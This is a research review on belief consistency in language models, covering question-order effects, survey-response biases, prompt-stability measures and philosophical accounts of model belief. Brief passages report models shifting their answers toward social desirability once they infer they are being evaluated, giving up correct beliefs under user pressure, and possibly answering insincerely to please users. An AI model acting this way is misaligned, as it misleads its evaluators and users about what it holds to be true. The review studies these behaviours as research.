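Asking about Gore first swaps *u* and *v*. This leaves the expression unchanged, so q is zero for every value of *u*, *v* and *r*. There is still an order effect, because Gore's rate is *v* in first place and *ru* + (1 − *r*)*v* in second, a difference of *r*(*u* − *v*).

With *u* = 0.50 and *v* = 0.68 from the published poll, and assuming *r* = 0.4, the model predicts 0.4 × 0.68 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 57.2% for Clinton in second place and 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 60.8% for Gore. These are close to the 57% and 60% that Gallup found.

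The model does less well on the pairs of answers. It predicts that the two answers differ in 30% of cases, but they differed for only about 22% of the people who answered yes or no. One likely reason is that the model treats a person's views of the two men as unrelated except for repetition, whereas in 1997 many people probably trusted or distrusted the whole administration. Dividing the population into supporters and opponents would make the predicted answers agree more often. The equality would still hold, because Kang also proves that if every group satisfies it, so does any mixture of them, provided that the mixture is the same in both orders.

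Wang and colleagues considered a repetition model and rejected it. The model predicts larger order effects when the two questions' first-place ratings are further apart, but Kang reports a correlation of only 0.04 in the human data. If all respondents are alike, the model also can't produce contrast, because repetition only pulls the two ratings together. In response, *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* presents a broader class of repetition models, which fit the data about as well as the quantum model. According to the paper, treating all respondents as alike can lead researchers to wrongly reject such models. Costello and Watts offer another classical explanation, in which people estimate probabilities with random error and the earlier question primes the later one.

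The quantum model has its own problem, described by Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014) in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*. Someone who is asked about Clinton, then Gore, then Clinton again will usually give the same answer about Clinton both times. In the 45-degree example, the question about Gore would erase the effect of the first answer, so someone who had said yes about Clinton would have only a 0.5 chance of saying yes again. Conventional quantum theory can account for repeated answers, but only in a way that rules out order effects.

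### Kang's test on a language model

In July 2026 Kang applied the equality to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model that answers without writing out its reasoning. As far as Kang could find, nobody had done this before with earlier answers left in the conversation. The 18 pairs of questions included 10 from old surveys, among them the Clinton and Gore pair. Three more copied old pairs with other names, such as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, in case the model had memorised the originals. Kang wrote the remaining five, most of them about a short scenario. For each pair, the procedure was:

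1. Ask the first question and read the probabilities of the two permitted answers.
2. Put one answer in the conversation as the model's own reply, ask the second question, and read the probabilities again.
3. Go back and do the same with the other first answer.
4. Multiply the probability of each first answer by the probabilities that follow it, which gives the chance of every pair of answers.
5. Repeat everything with the questions in reverse order.

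The third step is useful because a model may almost never give one of the answers. If it answers yes to the question about Clinton 99.9% of the time, a tester who only sampled conversations would see what follows a no in about one conversation in a thousand. Writing in each answer lets the tester measure both cases, and it lets commitment to the earlier answer affect the next one, as in an ordinary conversation.

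For the 13 pairs taken or adapted from surveys, the model had to reply "A" or "B". Kang ran each pair twice, with A standing for the first option in one run and the second option in the other, and averaged the results. Kang counted the equality as satisfied if q was within 0.02 of zero. That threshold would be too strict for most human data, but the model's probabilities have no sampling error.

By this rule, 5 pairs satisfied the equality and 13 violated it. But these results are weak evidence about how the model forms its answers, because nearly all the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Kang calls a pair *saturated* if more than half of its readings give one answer a probability above 0.99, and 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. Faulty readings didn't cause these extreme probabilities, since almost no probability went to words other than the two permitted answers, and sampled conversations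 agreed with the calculated figures in the cases Kang checked.

Saturation is a problem because if a model is always completely certain, q can only be −1, 0 or 1. In each order, the model's two answers either always differ or never do. If they differ in both orders or in neither, q is 0. If a single answer flips between orders, q is −1 or 1. We therefore can't tell from the size of q whether the model repeats itself, reasons from one answer to the next or does something else.

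One of the pairs from old surveys comes close to this. When the pair's first question came first, the model had a 0.39 chance of answering yes to both and a 0.61 chance of answering no to both, averaged over the two labellings. In the reverse order it always answered no to both. The two answers never differed, so the equality holds perfectly, although the order changed the rate of yes answers to each question by 39 points. Kang's figures imply that the 0.39 is an average of about 0.68 under one labelling and 0.09 under the other, so it doesn't reflect a moderate inclination to say yes.

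The labels had large effects elsewhere too. In 4 of the 13 pairs, the equality held under one assignment of A and B and failed under the other. For Clinton and Gore, q was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other. The average is +0.18, which is far from both values, and the corresponding figure for people is −0.003. A tester who used only one assignment would have reported a large effect whose direction depended on the assignment chosen.

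Kang then told the model to answer as an average adult American would have in the year of the original survey. This was possible for eight pairs, seven of which were saturated. This isn't very surprising, because an average respondent would presumably give the majority's answer every time. The instruction did change which answers the model gave. In one pair, q went from about zero to −1, so the answers now always differed in one order and never in the other.

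The saturation may come from training the model to follow instructions, from a preference for one of the letters, or from firm views on the questions. Kang's experiment can't separate these causes, and it covers only one model, with 4 billion parameters. Larger models, or models without instruction training, might spread their probabilities more widely.

Kang's results therefore don't show whether the model's answers follow a quantum-like rule. A violation excludes only the standard version of the quantum theory, and the repetition model shows that satisfying the equality wouldn't have confirmed the theory. Kang also checked whether q was larger than the combined change in the two yes rates, since a smaller q could result from one question directly influencing the answer to the other. No pair clearly exceeded this threshold, although two were too close to call.

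### Response biases in models and in people

Tjuatja and colleagues, whose 2024 study Kang cites, asked more broadly whether models react to the form of a survey as people do. They compared nine models with known human biases. The models mostly failed to show these biases, especially those trained on human feedback, and they reacted to changes that make no difference to people.

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) put World Values Survey questions to nine models in over 167,000 simulated interviews, with ten kinds of prompt change. All nine showed *recency bias*, favouring the last answer option, to varying degrees. A 2026 version with 18 models and 334,800 interviews found this bias in almost all of them. Larger models were generally more robust, but rewording a question still affected them all.

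This bias towards later options matches human behaviour only in part. According to Pew Research Center, people tend to choose later options when an interviewer reads them out over the telephone, but earlier ones when they read the list themselves. A model gets its options as text, which makes it more comparable to the people who read the list, and their bias is the opposite. People on the telephone may favour the last option because they remember it best, but the model's bias needs a different explanation because the whole list is in its prompt.

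Models also prefer some option labels to others. ELLIS's *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs* describes giving 43 models questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The order and labels of the options largely determined the answers, and models tended to choose whichever option was labelled "A". Such a preference could reverse a nearly certain answer in Kang's test.

Those experiments varied the options within a question. *CAPE* also varied the order of the questions in its personality tests. The questions measured five traits and came in random order, grouped by trait, or rotating from one trait to the next. Earlier research had found that order makes little difference to people's results. The profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo were similarly stable, while those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed a good deal, most when the questions were grouped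 by trait. Grouping puts similar questions next to each other, so a model that tends to repeat its last rating would give a more extreme profile.

All four models are now old. A stable profile is also limited evidence that question order has no effect. A trait score combines the answers to many questions, so individual answers can change in opposite directions and leave the score the same. A saturated model might also look stable because no change of order is enough to flip its answers.

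A model can also infer something from the number of questions it is asked. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues varied how many personality questions a model saw. They concluded that models can infer from the questions that they are being evaluated, and that their answers then shift towards what is socially desirable. People similarly understate how much they drink or overstate how often they go to church. Adding related questions to a prompt may therefore change a model's answer by revealing that it is being tested, without reminding it of any relevant fact. Adding the same number of unrelated questions wouldn't fully control for this if they looked less like a test.

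### What a percentage stands for

When 50% of people say that Clinton is honest, half may be sure that he is and the other half sure that he isn't, with nobody undecided. The same percentage from a model means something different.

| Where the answers come from | What "50% yes" means |
|---|---|
| A poll of many people | Half of the people said yes |
| One model's token probabilities | The model would say yes in about half of many fresh contexts |
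| One model playing many personas | Half of the simulated respondents said yes, whether or not each would say so again |

Saturation alone therefore doesn't make a model unlike a person. A person with a firm opinion would also be saturated if they could answer the same question a thousand times without remembering the earlier times. Kang's result is a problem for researchers who use one model's probabilities in place of a poll. Sampling more randomly wouldn't solve it, because the variation would still come from one source and not from differences between respondents.

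Personas are the closest imitation of a population, but their answers can be much more uniform than those of the people they represent. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, 193 questions from the World Values Survey while it played members of ten groups, such as Germans, conservatives or women. The model's answers were usually closer on average to the real ones with a persona than without, but they varied less and were often a single stereotyped reply. Further training on posts from each group's online forums brought the answers closer to the real ones on individual questions and made them more varied.

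Neither method reproduced the correlations between people's answers. Williams and colleagues calculated how strongly each pair of questions was correlated across the ten groups, then compared the simulated pattern with the real one. A perfect match would score 1, and two random halves of the human data scored 0.999. The personas scored 0.16. The further trained version scored slightly lower, at 0.09, even though it did better on single questions. A larger model might do better on both single questions and correlations.

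That study can't measure order effects, because the model answered each question separately. Williams and colleagues suggest instead having each simulated respondent answer a whole survey with its earlier answers in view. A test of the QQ equality would require every persona to answer both questions in both orders, with a separate conversation for each order. Using different personas for the two orders could create a violation even if each persona satisfied the equality.

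The researcher should report q for each persona as well as for the whole group. If q were +0.5 for half the personas and −0.5 for the other half, the average would be zero, and the simulated population would satisfy the equality even though no persona did.

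## Stability across prompts as a measure of belief

Measuring a violation rate requires a rule that links one answer to another. Without one, a tester can still change the prompt and see how much the model's answer to a single question varies. Three proposals from 2026 use this variation to measure how firmly a model holds an answer. They change the prompt in different ways, which affects whether they could detect the effect of raising an entailed question.

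### Adding a neutral sentence

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a short, uninformative sentence in front of a question and measure how far the model's answers shift. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they added that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They call their measure *cross-contextual consistency*, or C3:

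C3(*x*) = 1 − D(P(*Y* | *x*), P′(*Y* | *x*)).

P(*Y* | *x*) is the distribution of the model's answers to the question alone, and P′(*Y* | *x*) is the average distribution when neutral sentences come before the question. D is a distance between these two distributions that ranges from 0 to 1. The researchers sampled 30 answers for each distribution.

When the answer is a number, a letter or a single word, D is half the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of answer rates. If a model answers yes to the whale question 90% of the time when the question is asked alone, and 60% of the time after a neutral sentence, the rates of yes and of no each differ by 0.3. D is then ½ × (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.09, and C3 is 0.91.

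Random variation that is the same in both conditions doesn't lower the score. A model that says yes half the time with or without the added sentence scores 1. A model that gives a different wrong answer every time also scores 1 by this formula, because no answer becomes more or less common. Wu and colleagues' models mostly got the factual questions in SimpleQA wrong, and the average score reported there was within about 0.17 of the average success rate, so it must have been low. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, and their program may not follow it exactly. They also tried a simpler score, the chance that an answer with an added sentence matches an answer without one. This score is lower when answers are scattered, and it worked about as well on SimpleQA.

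The table shows how well C3 and three other measures separate questions that a model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. The figures are AUROCs, averaged over 16 models. An AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model usually gets right scores higher than a randomly chosen one it usually gets wrong, so random scores would give 0.5. *Self-consistency* is how often a model's answers agree when the same prompt is repeated, and the paraphrasing measure is how often they agree when the question is reworded.

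| Questions | C3 | Self-consistency | Paraphrasing | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
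| MMLU high school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

C3 did best on all six sets, but it led self-consistency by between 0.015 and 0.079. On the statistics questions, it was only a little better than guessing. Its AUROC there ranged from 0.49 for GPT-4.1 nano to 0.79 for the largest Llama model, and self-consistency did better than C3 for 4 of the 16 models. C3 generally predicted correctness better for the larger models in the Llama and Mistral families.

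Part of the signal comes from adding text of any kind. When Wu and colleagues replaced the neutral sentences with random snippets of web text, the AUROC on SimpleQA fell only from 0.823 to 0.801, still slightly above the score for self-consistency.

They introduce C3 with a discussion of logical entailment, but their test deliberately leaves out entailed questions. They had GPT-4.1 write the added sentences and told it that each one must not support, imply or contradict the answer, and must use different names from the question. These rules exclude "whales are mammals", which mentions whales and supports the answer that they have hair. To check that the added sentences were neutral, they compared how many statistics questions each model answered correctly with and without those sentences, and found no consistent rise or fall across 26 models. A premise question that helped a model find the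 right answer would fail this check. A model could therefore deny that whales have hair after every neutral sentence, score 1, and still change its answer after the two questions about mammals.

### Persistence given the model's other beliefs

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, score a belief by how well it holds up alongside everything else the model accepts. In their example, a model is equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is therefore more fragile than its belief about Paris, although the two look equally strong when tested separately.

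The idea comes from the philosopher Leitgeb. On Leitgeb's theory, a belief is stable if it stays probable enough to count as a belief given any other proposition that the person doesn't disbelieve. Dies and colleagues turn this yes-or-no condition into a share, which they call *graded belief stability*:

γ(P) = (number of statements *x* for which Pr(P | *x*) > *t*) ÷ (number of statements *x*).

Here *x* ranges over every other statement in the test that the model believes or has no view on, and *t* is the threshold for belief. If a belief stays above *t* given 900 of 1,000 such statements, its stability is 0.9.

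The researchers didn't ask the models for these probabilities. They estimated them from the models' activations, in four steps:

1. They trained a probe to classify statements as true, false or neither. The third class consisted of statements about invented things, such as that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates.
2. They counted a new statement as a belief if the probe classified it as true, and as a suspended judgement if the probe classified it as neither.
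3. They set *t* to the lowest probability of truth that the probe gave to any belief.
4. They trained a second probe on sentences of the form "Given *x*, P" and used its probability of truth as Pr(P | *x*).

They did this for 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they found 629 beliefs about cities and tested each against 1,212 other statements. Beliefs about cities were the most stable, with a typical score of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. A second way of estimating the conditional probabilities gave scores much closer to 1, so the ranking of beliefs is more meaningful than the scores.

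Stability is partly distinct from how strongly a model holds a belief, since the probability of a belief explained less than half of the variation in its stability. After adjusting for probability, the same statements still tended to be unusually stable or fragile across different models, though the correlations were modest, with medians between 0.23 and 0.31.

Dies and colleagues then tested whether stability predicts how a model responds when its answers are challenged. They paired beliefs that had nearly equal probabilities but different stability scores. They asked the model whether each statement was true or false, then challenged its answer three times with remarks such as "Are you sure about that? Could you check your answer again?" After each challenge they measured the change in the probability of the model's original answer, then averaged the size of the three changes.

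The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the differences were small, with medians of 1 to 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 combinations, was entirely positive in 11, and entirely negative in one. A rise in confidence also counts as movement, so these figures don't show that models abandoned their less stable beliefs more often.

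Unlike C3, graded stability could in principle detect the effect of a premise, because the statements it conditions on can bear on the belief. In practice nearly all of them are irrelevant, as "Surat is in India" is to where Oslo is. Suppose a model believes whales have no hair, and this belief falls below the threshold only given "whales are mammals" or "all mammals have hair". If those are two of 1,212 statements, the belief's stability score would still be 0.998. The measure also conditions on only one statement at a time, whereas inferring that whales have hair requires both premises.

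A low score may also reflect the sensitivity to unrelated text that Schouten and colleagues found in their probes. A tester could check for this by calculating stability separately for related and unrelated statements. If the two scores were about equal, the tester would learn little from the measure about how the model's beliefs support one another.

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

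Smolin and Wilder expect a model's answers to vary between prompts, and ask whether a single underlying degree of belief can explain the pattern. They use 16 prompts in each of three domains, with 500 cases per domain. The first domain is the kidney disease screening described earlier. In the second, the model reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which some players have secret roles, and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it predicts which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result. In each domain, 3 prompts ask how probable the event is and 13 ask for a decision that depends on it.

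For each case, Smolin and Wilder assume a hidden degree of belief *z* between 0 and 1. The chance that the model takes the action in yes-or-no decision *j* is given by

logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(*z*), where logit(*p*) = log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

In the kidney example, *a*ⱼ = 1 means the model recommends the test. The slope βⱼ must be positive so that a higher degree of belief always makes the action more likely. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(*z*) = −αⱼ ÷ βⱼ, which gives its effective threshold for that prompt. The researchers fix the scale by assuming that the probability the model gives as a number equals *z* on average.

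In a made-up example, a model's threshold for recommending the test is a 20% chance of disease. With a slope of 3, it recommends the test for 83% of patients when *z* is 0.3 and for 8% when *z* is 0.1. With a slope of 0.5, the rates are 57% and 40%, so *z* hardly helps predict the decision.

The equation is deliberately simple, because a flexible enough formula could encode any set of answers in one number, which then wouldn't deserve to be called a belief. Wilder argues in a separate essay that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, so the prediction also has to work the way a belief would. Adding a second hidden number or allowing a curved relationship did not noticeably improve the predictions.

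Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation on some cases and tested it on others. In one test they inferred *z* from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and in another they did the reverse. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable of their nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variance in their answers. Scores broadly followed the models' general ability, with less capable models scoring much lower.

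The researchers also ran a harder test, in which they predicted decisions in a framing or domain they had left out of the fitting. Predictions were still good for the capable models but became much less accurate for the weaker ones. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, so one question may be enough to measure a strong model's degree of belief.

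Weaker models also had different thresholds for prompts that should have been equivalent. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to recommend the same action when the prompt stated a probability threshold. Smolin and Wilder conclude that such a model can still have degrees of belief, because its answers in each framing rise and fall with the same hidden number. They also conclude that it doesn't reliably convert those degrees of belief into the probabilities requested in the prompt. The strongest model showed hardly any of these differences.

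The prompts about a case all concern one fact, so this method can't detect a conflict between beliefs about different facts. A model could have a steady *z* near 0 for "whales have hair" and steady values near 1 for the two premises, and each set of answers would fit the equation perfectly.

### Branching a model after it has reasoned

Smolin and Wilder's method also measures how far a model's degree of belief changes between runs. They prompted Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about how likely the event was in a given case, without asking for a number. They collected five separate pieces of reasoning for each case, then continued each one five times, asking for a probability each time. With 30 cases, this gave 750 probabilities for each model in each domain.

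The choice of reasoning typically explained about half of the variance in the probabilities that a model gave for a case. The rest was variation between continuations of the same reasoning. If the reasoning had made no difference, probabilities that followed the same piece of reasoning would have been no more alike than any others for that case.

In a second experiment, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning for each case and put all 16 prompts after each one. They then predicted answers from other answers that followed either the same reasoning or different reasoning about the same case. Predictions from the same reasoning were generally better, sometimes by a lot. Predictions from different reasoning were still usually better than chance, so a model's runs also had a good deal in common.

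The experiment doesn't show how the reasoning makes the answers more alike. It may lead the model to weigh the evidence differently. But if the reasoning ends with a remark such as "this patient is at low risk", that remark is in the context for every continuation, and the model could also give similar answers by sticking to it. A tester could separate these explanations by deleting the concluding sentences from the reasoning and measuring how much of the similarity remains.

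### What counts as noise and what counts as a change of belief

The three methods treat the same variation in different ways.

| Method | Treats as noise | Treats as instability or a change of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-contextual consistency | Variation between repeated answers, if it is the same with and without the added sentence | Any shift in the answer rates after a neutral sentence |
| Graded belief stability | Any change that leaves the belief above the threshold | A fall to the threshold or below it, whether or not the other statement is relevant |
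| Latent belief model | Random variation in single answers, and steady differences between framings | A shift that affects many answers about the same case together |

Suppose a model says whales have no hair when asked alone, but says they do when asked after the two premise questions. If a tester broke Wu and colleagues' rule and used the premise questions as the added text, C3 would be low. Wu and colleagues take a low score as a sign that the answer lacks support, but here the model may have made a sound inference. Graded stability also counts a justified change against a belief, and Dies and colleagues acknowledge that revising a belief can be the right response to new information.

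The latent belief model is more useful here because it uses several answers. A tester could adapt the branching experiment by replacing the reasoning with the two premise questions, left unanswered. The tester would then ask about whales in 16 ways, including bets and stated probabilities. If all the answers moved towards yes together, *z* would have changed. If only the plain yes-or-no answer changed, the premise questions would have affected that answer without changing the degree of belief behind the others. The tester would again need the control with two unrelated questions. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

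### Answers that are stable and wrong

A model can give the same wrong answer whatever the prompt. Wu and colleagues divided their questions into four groups, according to whether accuracy and C3 were above or below the median. They call questions with low accuracy and high C3 "biased", because the models consistently gave wrong answers. The statistics questions included many of these, which helps explain why C3 predicted correctness so poorly in that subject. They call questions with high accuracy and low C3 "brittle". Many of the programming questions were in this group, which may mean that the models had memorised the solutions.

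The other two methods have the same weakness. Dies and colleagues allow a false statement to count as a belief, and they point out that a mistake that survived all counterevidence would be highly stable. Smolin and Wilder infer *z* without using the true outcome. A model that judged the risk of kidney disease only by household income could give 16 answers that agreed closely with one another, and the equation would predict them well.

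This is a fault only if a tester uses stability as a sign of accuracy. People also hold false beliefs firmly, and a measure of belief should give those beliefs high scores. A more serious problem is that an answer can be stable for reasons unrelated to the question. A model that always chose option A would have a C3 of 1 on every multiple-choice question. The latent belief model handles this better because concordance ignores pairs of cases in which the model gave the same answer, so repeating an answer doesn't raise the score. A tester who uses C3 can catch the problem by shuffling the options, since the content of the model's answer would then keep changing.

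## What inconsistent answers show about belief

Suppose a tester finds that a model denies that whales have hair when asked only that, but says that they do after the two questions about mammals. A researcher might conclude that the model never really believed that whales are mammals, and argue as follows:

1. Whoever believes something answers in line with that belief and its plain consequences.
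2. The model's answers about those consequences depend on whether the tester has raised the related questions.
3. So the model lacks the belief.

The conclusion is too strong for the whale case, where the model's first answer shows at most that it lacks one of the two premise beliefs. The argument works better when a single belief entails the answer, for example when a model gives the right date for the first Moon landing but the wrong month.

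### Whether believers always draw plain consequences

If the first premise allows no exceptions, it is false for people. A fifth of Sommer and Lombrozo's participants contradicted themselves when the target question came first, but hardly anyone would conclude that those participants had no beliefs about the subject.

The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis offer the best defence of the premise. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, both treat coherence as a precondition for having any beliefs at all. If someone said that whales are mammals, but also that they breathe through gills, lay eggs and are a kind of shark, a listener would soon suspect that this person was repeating a phrase or meant something else by "mammal".

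Davidson requires only that a person's beliefs be largely coherent. This supports the weaker premise that a believer gets most of the obvious consequences of their beliefs right, which a single mistake can't refute.

An invented example shows how much the overall rate of missed consequences matters. Suppose a researcher is 90% confident that a model's answers about animals express beliefs, or odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that a system with beliefs misses a plain consequence of them 10% of the time, and a system without beliefs misses it 50% of the time. Each miss then multiplies the odds by 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, and each correct answer multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. After two misses, the odds are 9 × 0.2² = 0.36 to 1, a probability of 26%. But if the model also gets eight other consequences right, the odds rise to 0.36 × 1.8⁸, or about 40 to 1. On these assumptions, the researcher should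 end up more confident than at the start that the model has beliefs, even though it missed two consequences in ten.

Nobody knows the real error rates, and a model's mistakes are unlikely to be independent of one another. The rates should also depend on how obvious the consequence is. A believer will rarely fail to infer the month from a date, so a mistake there is stronger evidence against belief than a failure to notice that 107 is prime.

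### Whether the answers express beliefs

Nobody appears to have tested the second premise on ordinary language models with bare premise questions. Even if such questions did change a model's answer, its beliefs might stay the same.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, make a similar argument about beliefs that much else depends on, such as that 2 + 2 = 4. They made a false claim, waited for the model to reject it, and then applied up to 20 kinds of pressure in one conversation. For example, they told the model that friends should trust each other, or that its certainty was only a product of its training data. They never offered evidence for the false claim itself. They found ways to make every model they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, either accept a false claim or suspend judgement. They conclude only that the models didn't protect these propositions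 as core beliefs under the test conditions.

Sokol and colleagues' results don't show how often models gave way, because they ran each conversation five times and recorded a model as giving way at a turn if it did so in any run. A model that gives way at a turn in 10% of runs would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of being recorded as giving way there. They also acknowledge that a model may have been accommodating the user, following instructions or reasoning from a supposition, and that they didn't run the same conversations with people.

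Any changed answer could have an explanation other than a change in belief. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. One of their replies is that a model's answers may vary because it has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes.

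Insincerity is a more plausible explanation in conversations full of pressure than for the whale question, where neither answer is obviously more pleasing. A defender of the argument can also object that if any awkward answer can be dismissed as insincere, then no answer is evidence of belief, including the consistent ones. To answer that objection, a researcher needs independent evidence of what the model believes, such as a decision that makes sense only if the model believes that whales have hair.

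### Whether models ought to be consistent

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model that contradicts itself is irrational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but standards of rationality don't apply to objects such as toasters.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that the standard of consistency applies to some language models but not to others. Believing something false is a mistake, but imagining it is not. When developers have only trained a model to predict text, its internal states have the function of predicting text well, whether or not the text is true. Much of that text is contradictory, so a model that reproduces the contradictions is working correctly. The researchers conclude that such a model has no beliefs and needn't be consistent. But if developers then train it to be truthful, its internal states can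 acquire the function of being true. Consistency then matters, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

The same reasoning applies to probabilities. Suppose a model gives both a statement and its negation a probability of 0.6. One of them is true and the other false, so the sum of squared errors is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. With a probability of 0.5 for each, the sum would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The second pair is coherent because it adds up to 1. Its error is smaller whichever statement is true, which is a reason to prefer it if the goal is truth.

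Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. It is therefore debatable whether this training makes truth the model's aim.

Contradictory training text also makes a violation rate hard to interpret. A model trained to be truthful may contradict itself because it is irrational or because it learned contradictory text. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to train a model from scratch on text whose consistency is known. Hofweber and colleagues report that in their experiments of this kind, a model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent its training text was. Some of a model's violation rate may therefore come from its training text.

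### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

To show what a model can learn from contradictory text, Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, invented an encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three kinds of authors. The first kind believed one set of propositions, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten propositions by a single author, with no label for the author's kind.

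Andreas trained a small neural network on these articles and used it to generate new ones. Of the new articles, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first kind of author, it wrote as that author would 89% of the time.

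The network's articles contradicted one another, but about two thirds were individually coherent. Andreas argues that we shouldn't expect a model trained on authors with incompatible beliefs to have beliefs as a whole, because the beliefs belong to the authors it imitates.

A similar model could fail a consistency test. Suppose half the authors believe that whales are mammals with hair, and the other half believe that whales are hairless fish. All of them agree that mammals have hair. When each question is asked in a fresh context, the model answers half the time that whales are mammals and, independently, half the time that they have no hair. It therefore breaks the rule in half of the cases where it answers that whales are mammals. When both questions are asked in a single conversation, its second answer matches the kind of author its first answer reflected, so it never breaks the rule.

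Premise questions could also change an answer by leading the model to continue as a well-informed author would. "Are whales mammals?" sounds like part of a biology quiz, and that context could improve the model's answer about whether whales have hair even if it inferred nothing from the premises. A tester could check this by using other biology questions as a control, such as whether all birds have feathers. If they helped as much as the premise questions, the improvement probably came from a change in the kind of author the model was imitating.

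The encyclopedia is much simpler than real training text. Developers also train current assistants to respond as one helpful character, so their answers should vary less between fresh contexts than the encyclopedia's articles do.

### Who the believer would be

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several candidates for what has a model's mental states. The choice among them determines what it means when answers conflict across fresh contexts. For example, if the beliefs belong to authors the model imitates, two conflicting answers may not come from the same believer.

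| Candidate | What it is | What a conflict between fresh contexts means |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights and the function they compute | One believer contradicts itself |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | Two believers disagree |
| Thread | One conversation, even if the software switches models partway through | Two believers disagree |
| Persona within an instance | A character in one conversation | Two believers disagree |
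| Persona of a model | A character that the model adopts in many conversations | One believer contradicts itself, if both answers come from the same character |

A particular piece of hardware is a poor candidate for what holds a model's beliefs, because a conversation may run on several servers that may each be handling many other conversations at once.

Chalmers favours the thread, rather than the model, as the believer. As Beckmann and Butlin recount, he rejects the model partly because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and partly because it behaves so differently in different contexts. The second reason causes a problem for consistency tests. If conflicting answers are enough to show that there were two believers, comparing answers from fresh contexts can never reveal one inconsistent believer. Researchers should therefore decide which candidate to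 treat as the believer before they see the results.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that any believer lasts through a conversation, because he thinks only the transcript and the similarity of the models that process it connect each step to the next. Keeling and Street (2026) call his view *illusionism* about characters, meaning that users project a mind onto the character they are talking to. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also passes much internal information from one step to the next. When Llama 3 70B predicts a token after 100 others, it can draw on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. But the transcript and the weights together determine those numbers, so Birch could respond that they add no independent connection.

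Goldstein and Levinstein mention the distinction philosophers draw between *dispositional* beliefs, which a person has even when asleep, and *occurrent* beliefs, which are active at a given moment. In a language model, the weights would store dispositional representations, and the activations during a conversation would be occurrent ones. The weights might then store the fact that whales are mammals, but a conversation that begins with the question about hair might not activate it. This fits research showing that models can fail to recall facts they have stored.

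Conflicting answers in separate new conversations matter to users whichever explanation is right. Someone who asks about a medicine cannot know whether the model would have answered differently in another conversation.

### Whether question-relative belief excuses any contradiction

Treating belief as relative to a question also seems to make inconsistency harmless, because a defender can say that conflicting answers express beliefs about different questions. A defender who can always divide the questions further can excuse any set of answers, as with Egan's fragments.

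An account that places no limits on how beliefs combine only lists what the model said and predicts nothing about its next answer. This is a serious objection, because prediction is the main reason to attribute beliefs to a model. Beckmann and Butlin recount Goldstein and Lederman's requirement that a believer's beliefs and desires should be fairly simple and should successfully predict its behaviour, without dividing the system too finely.

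Hoek's account is less vulnerable because his closure conditions rule out some combinations of answers, such as the right date with the wrong month. It also predicts that a contradiction will disappear once the believer considers the questions together. But a defender can still explain away a contradiction by saying that the model answered all three questions without connecting them.

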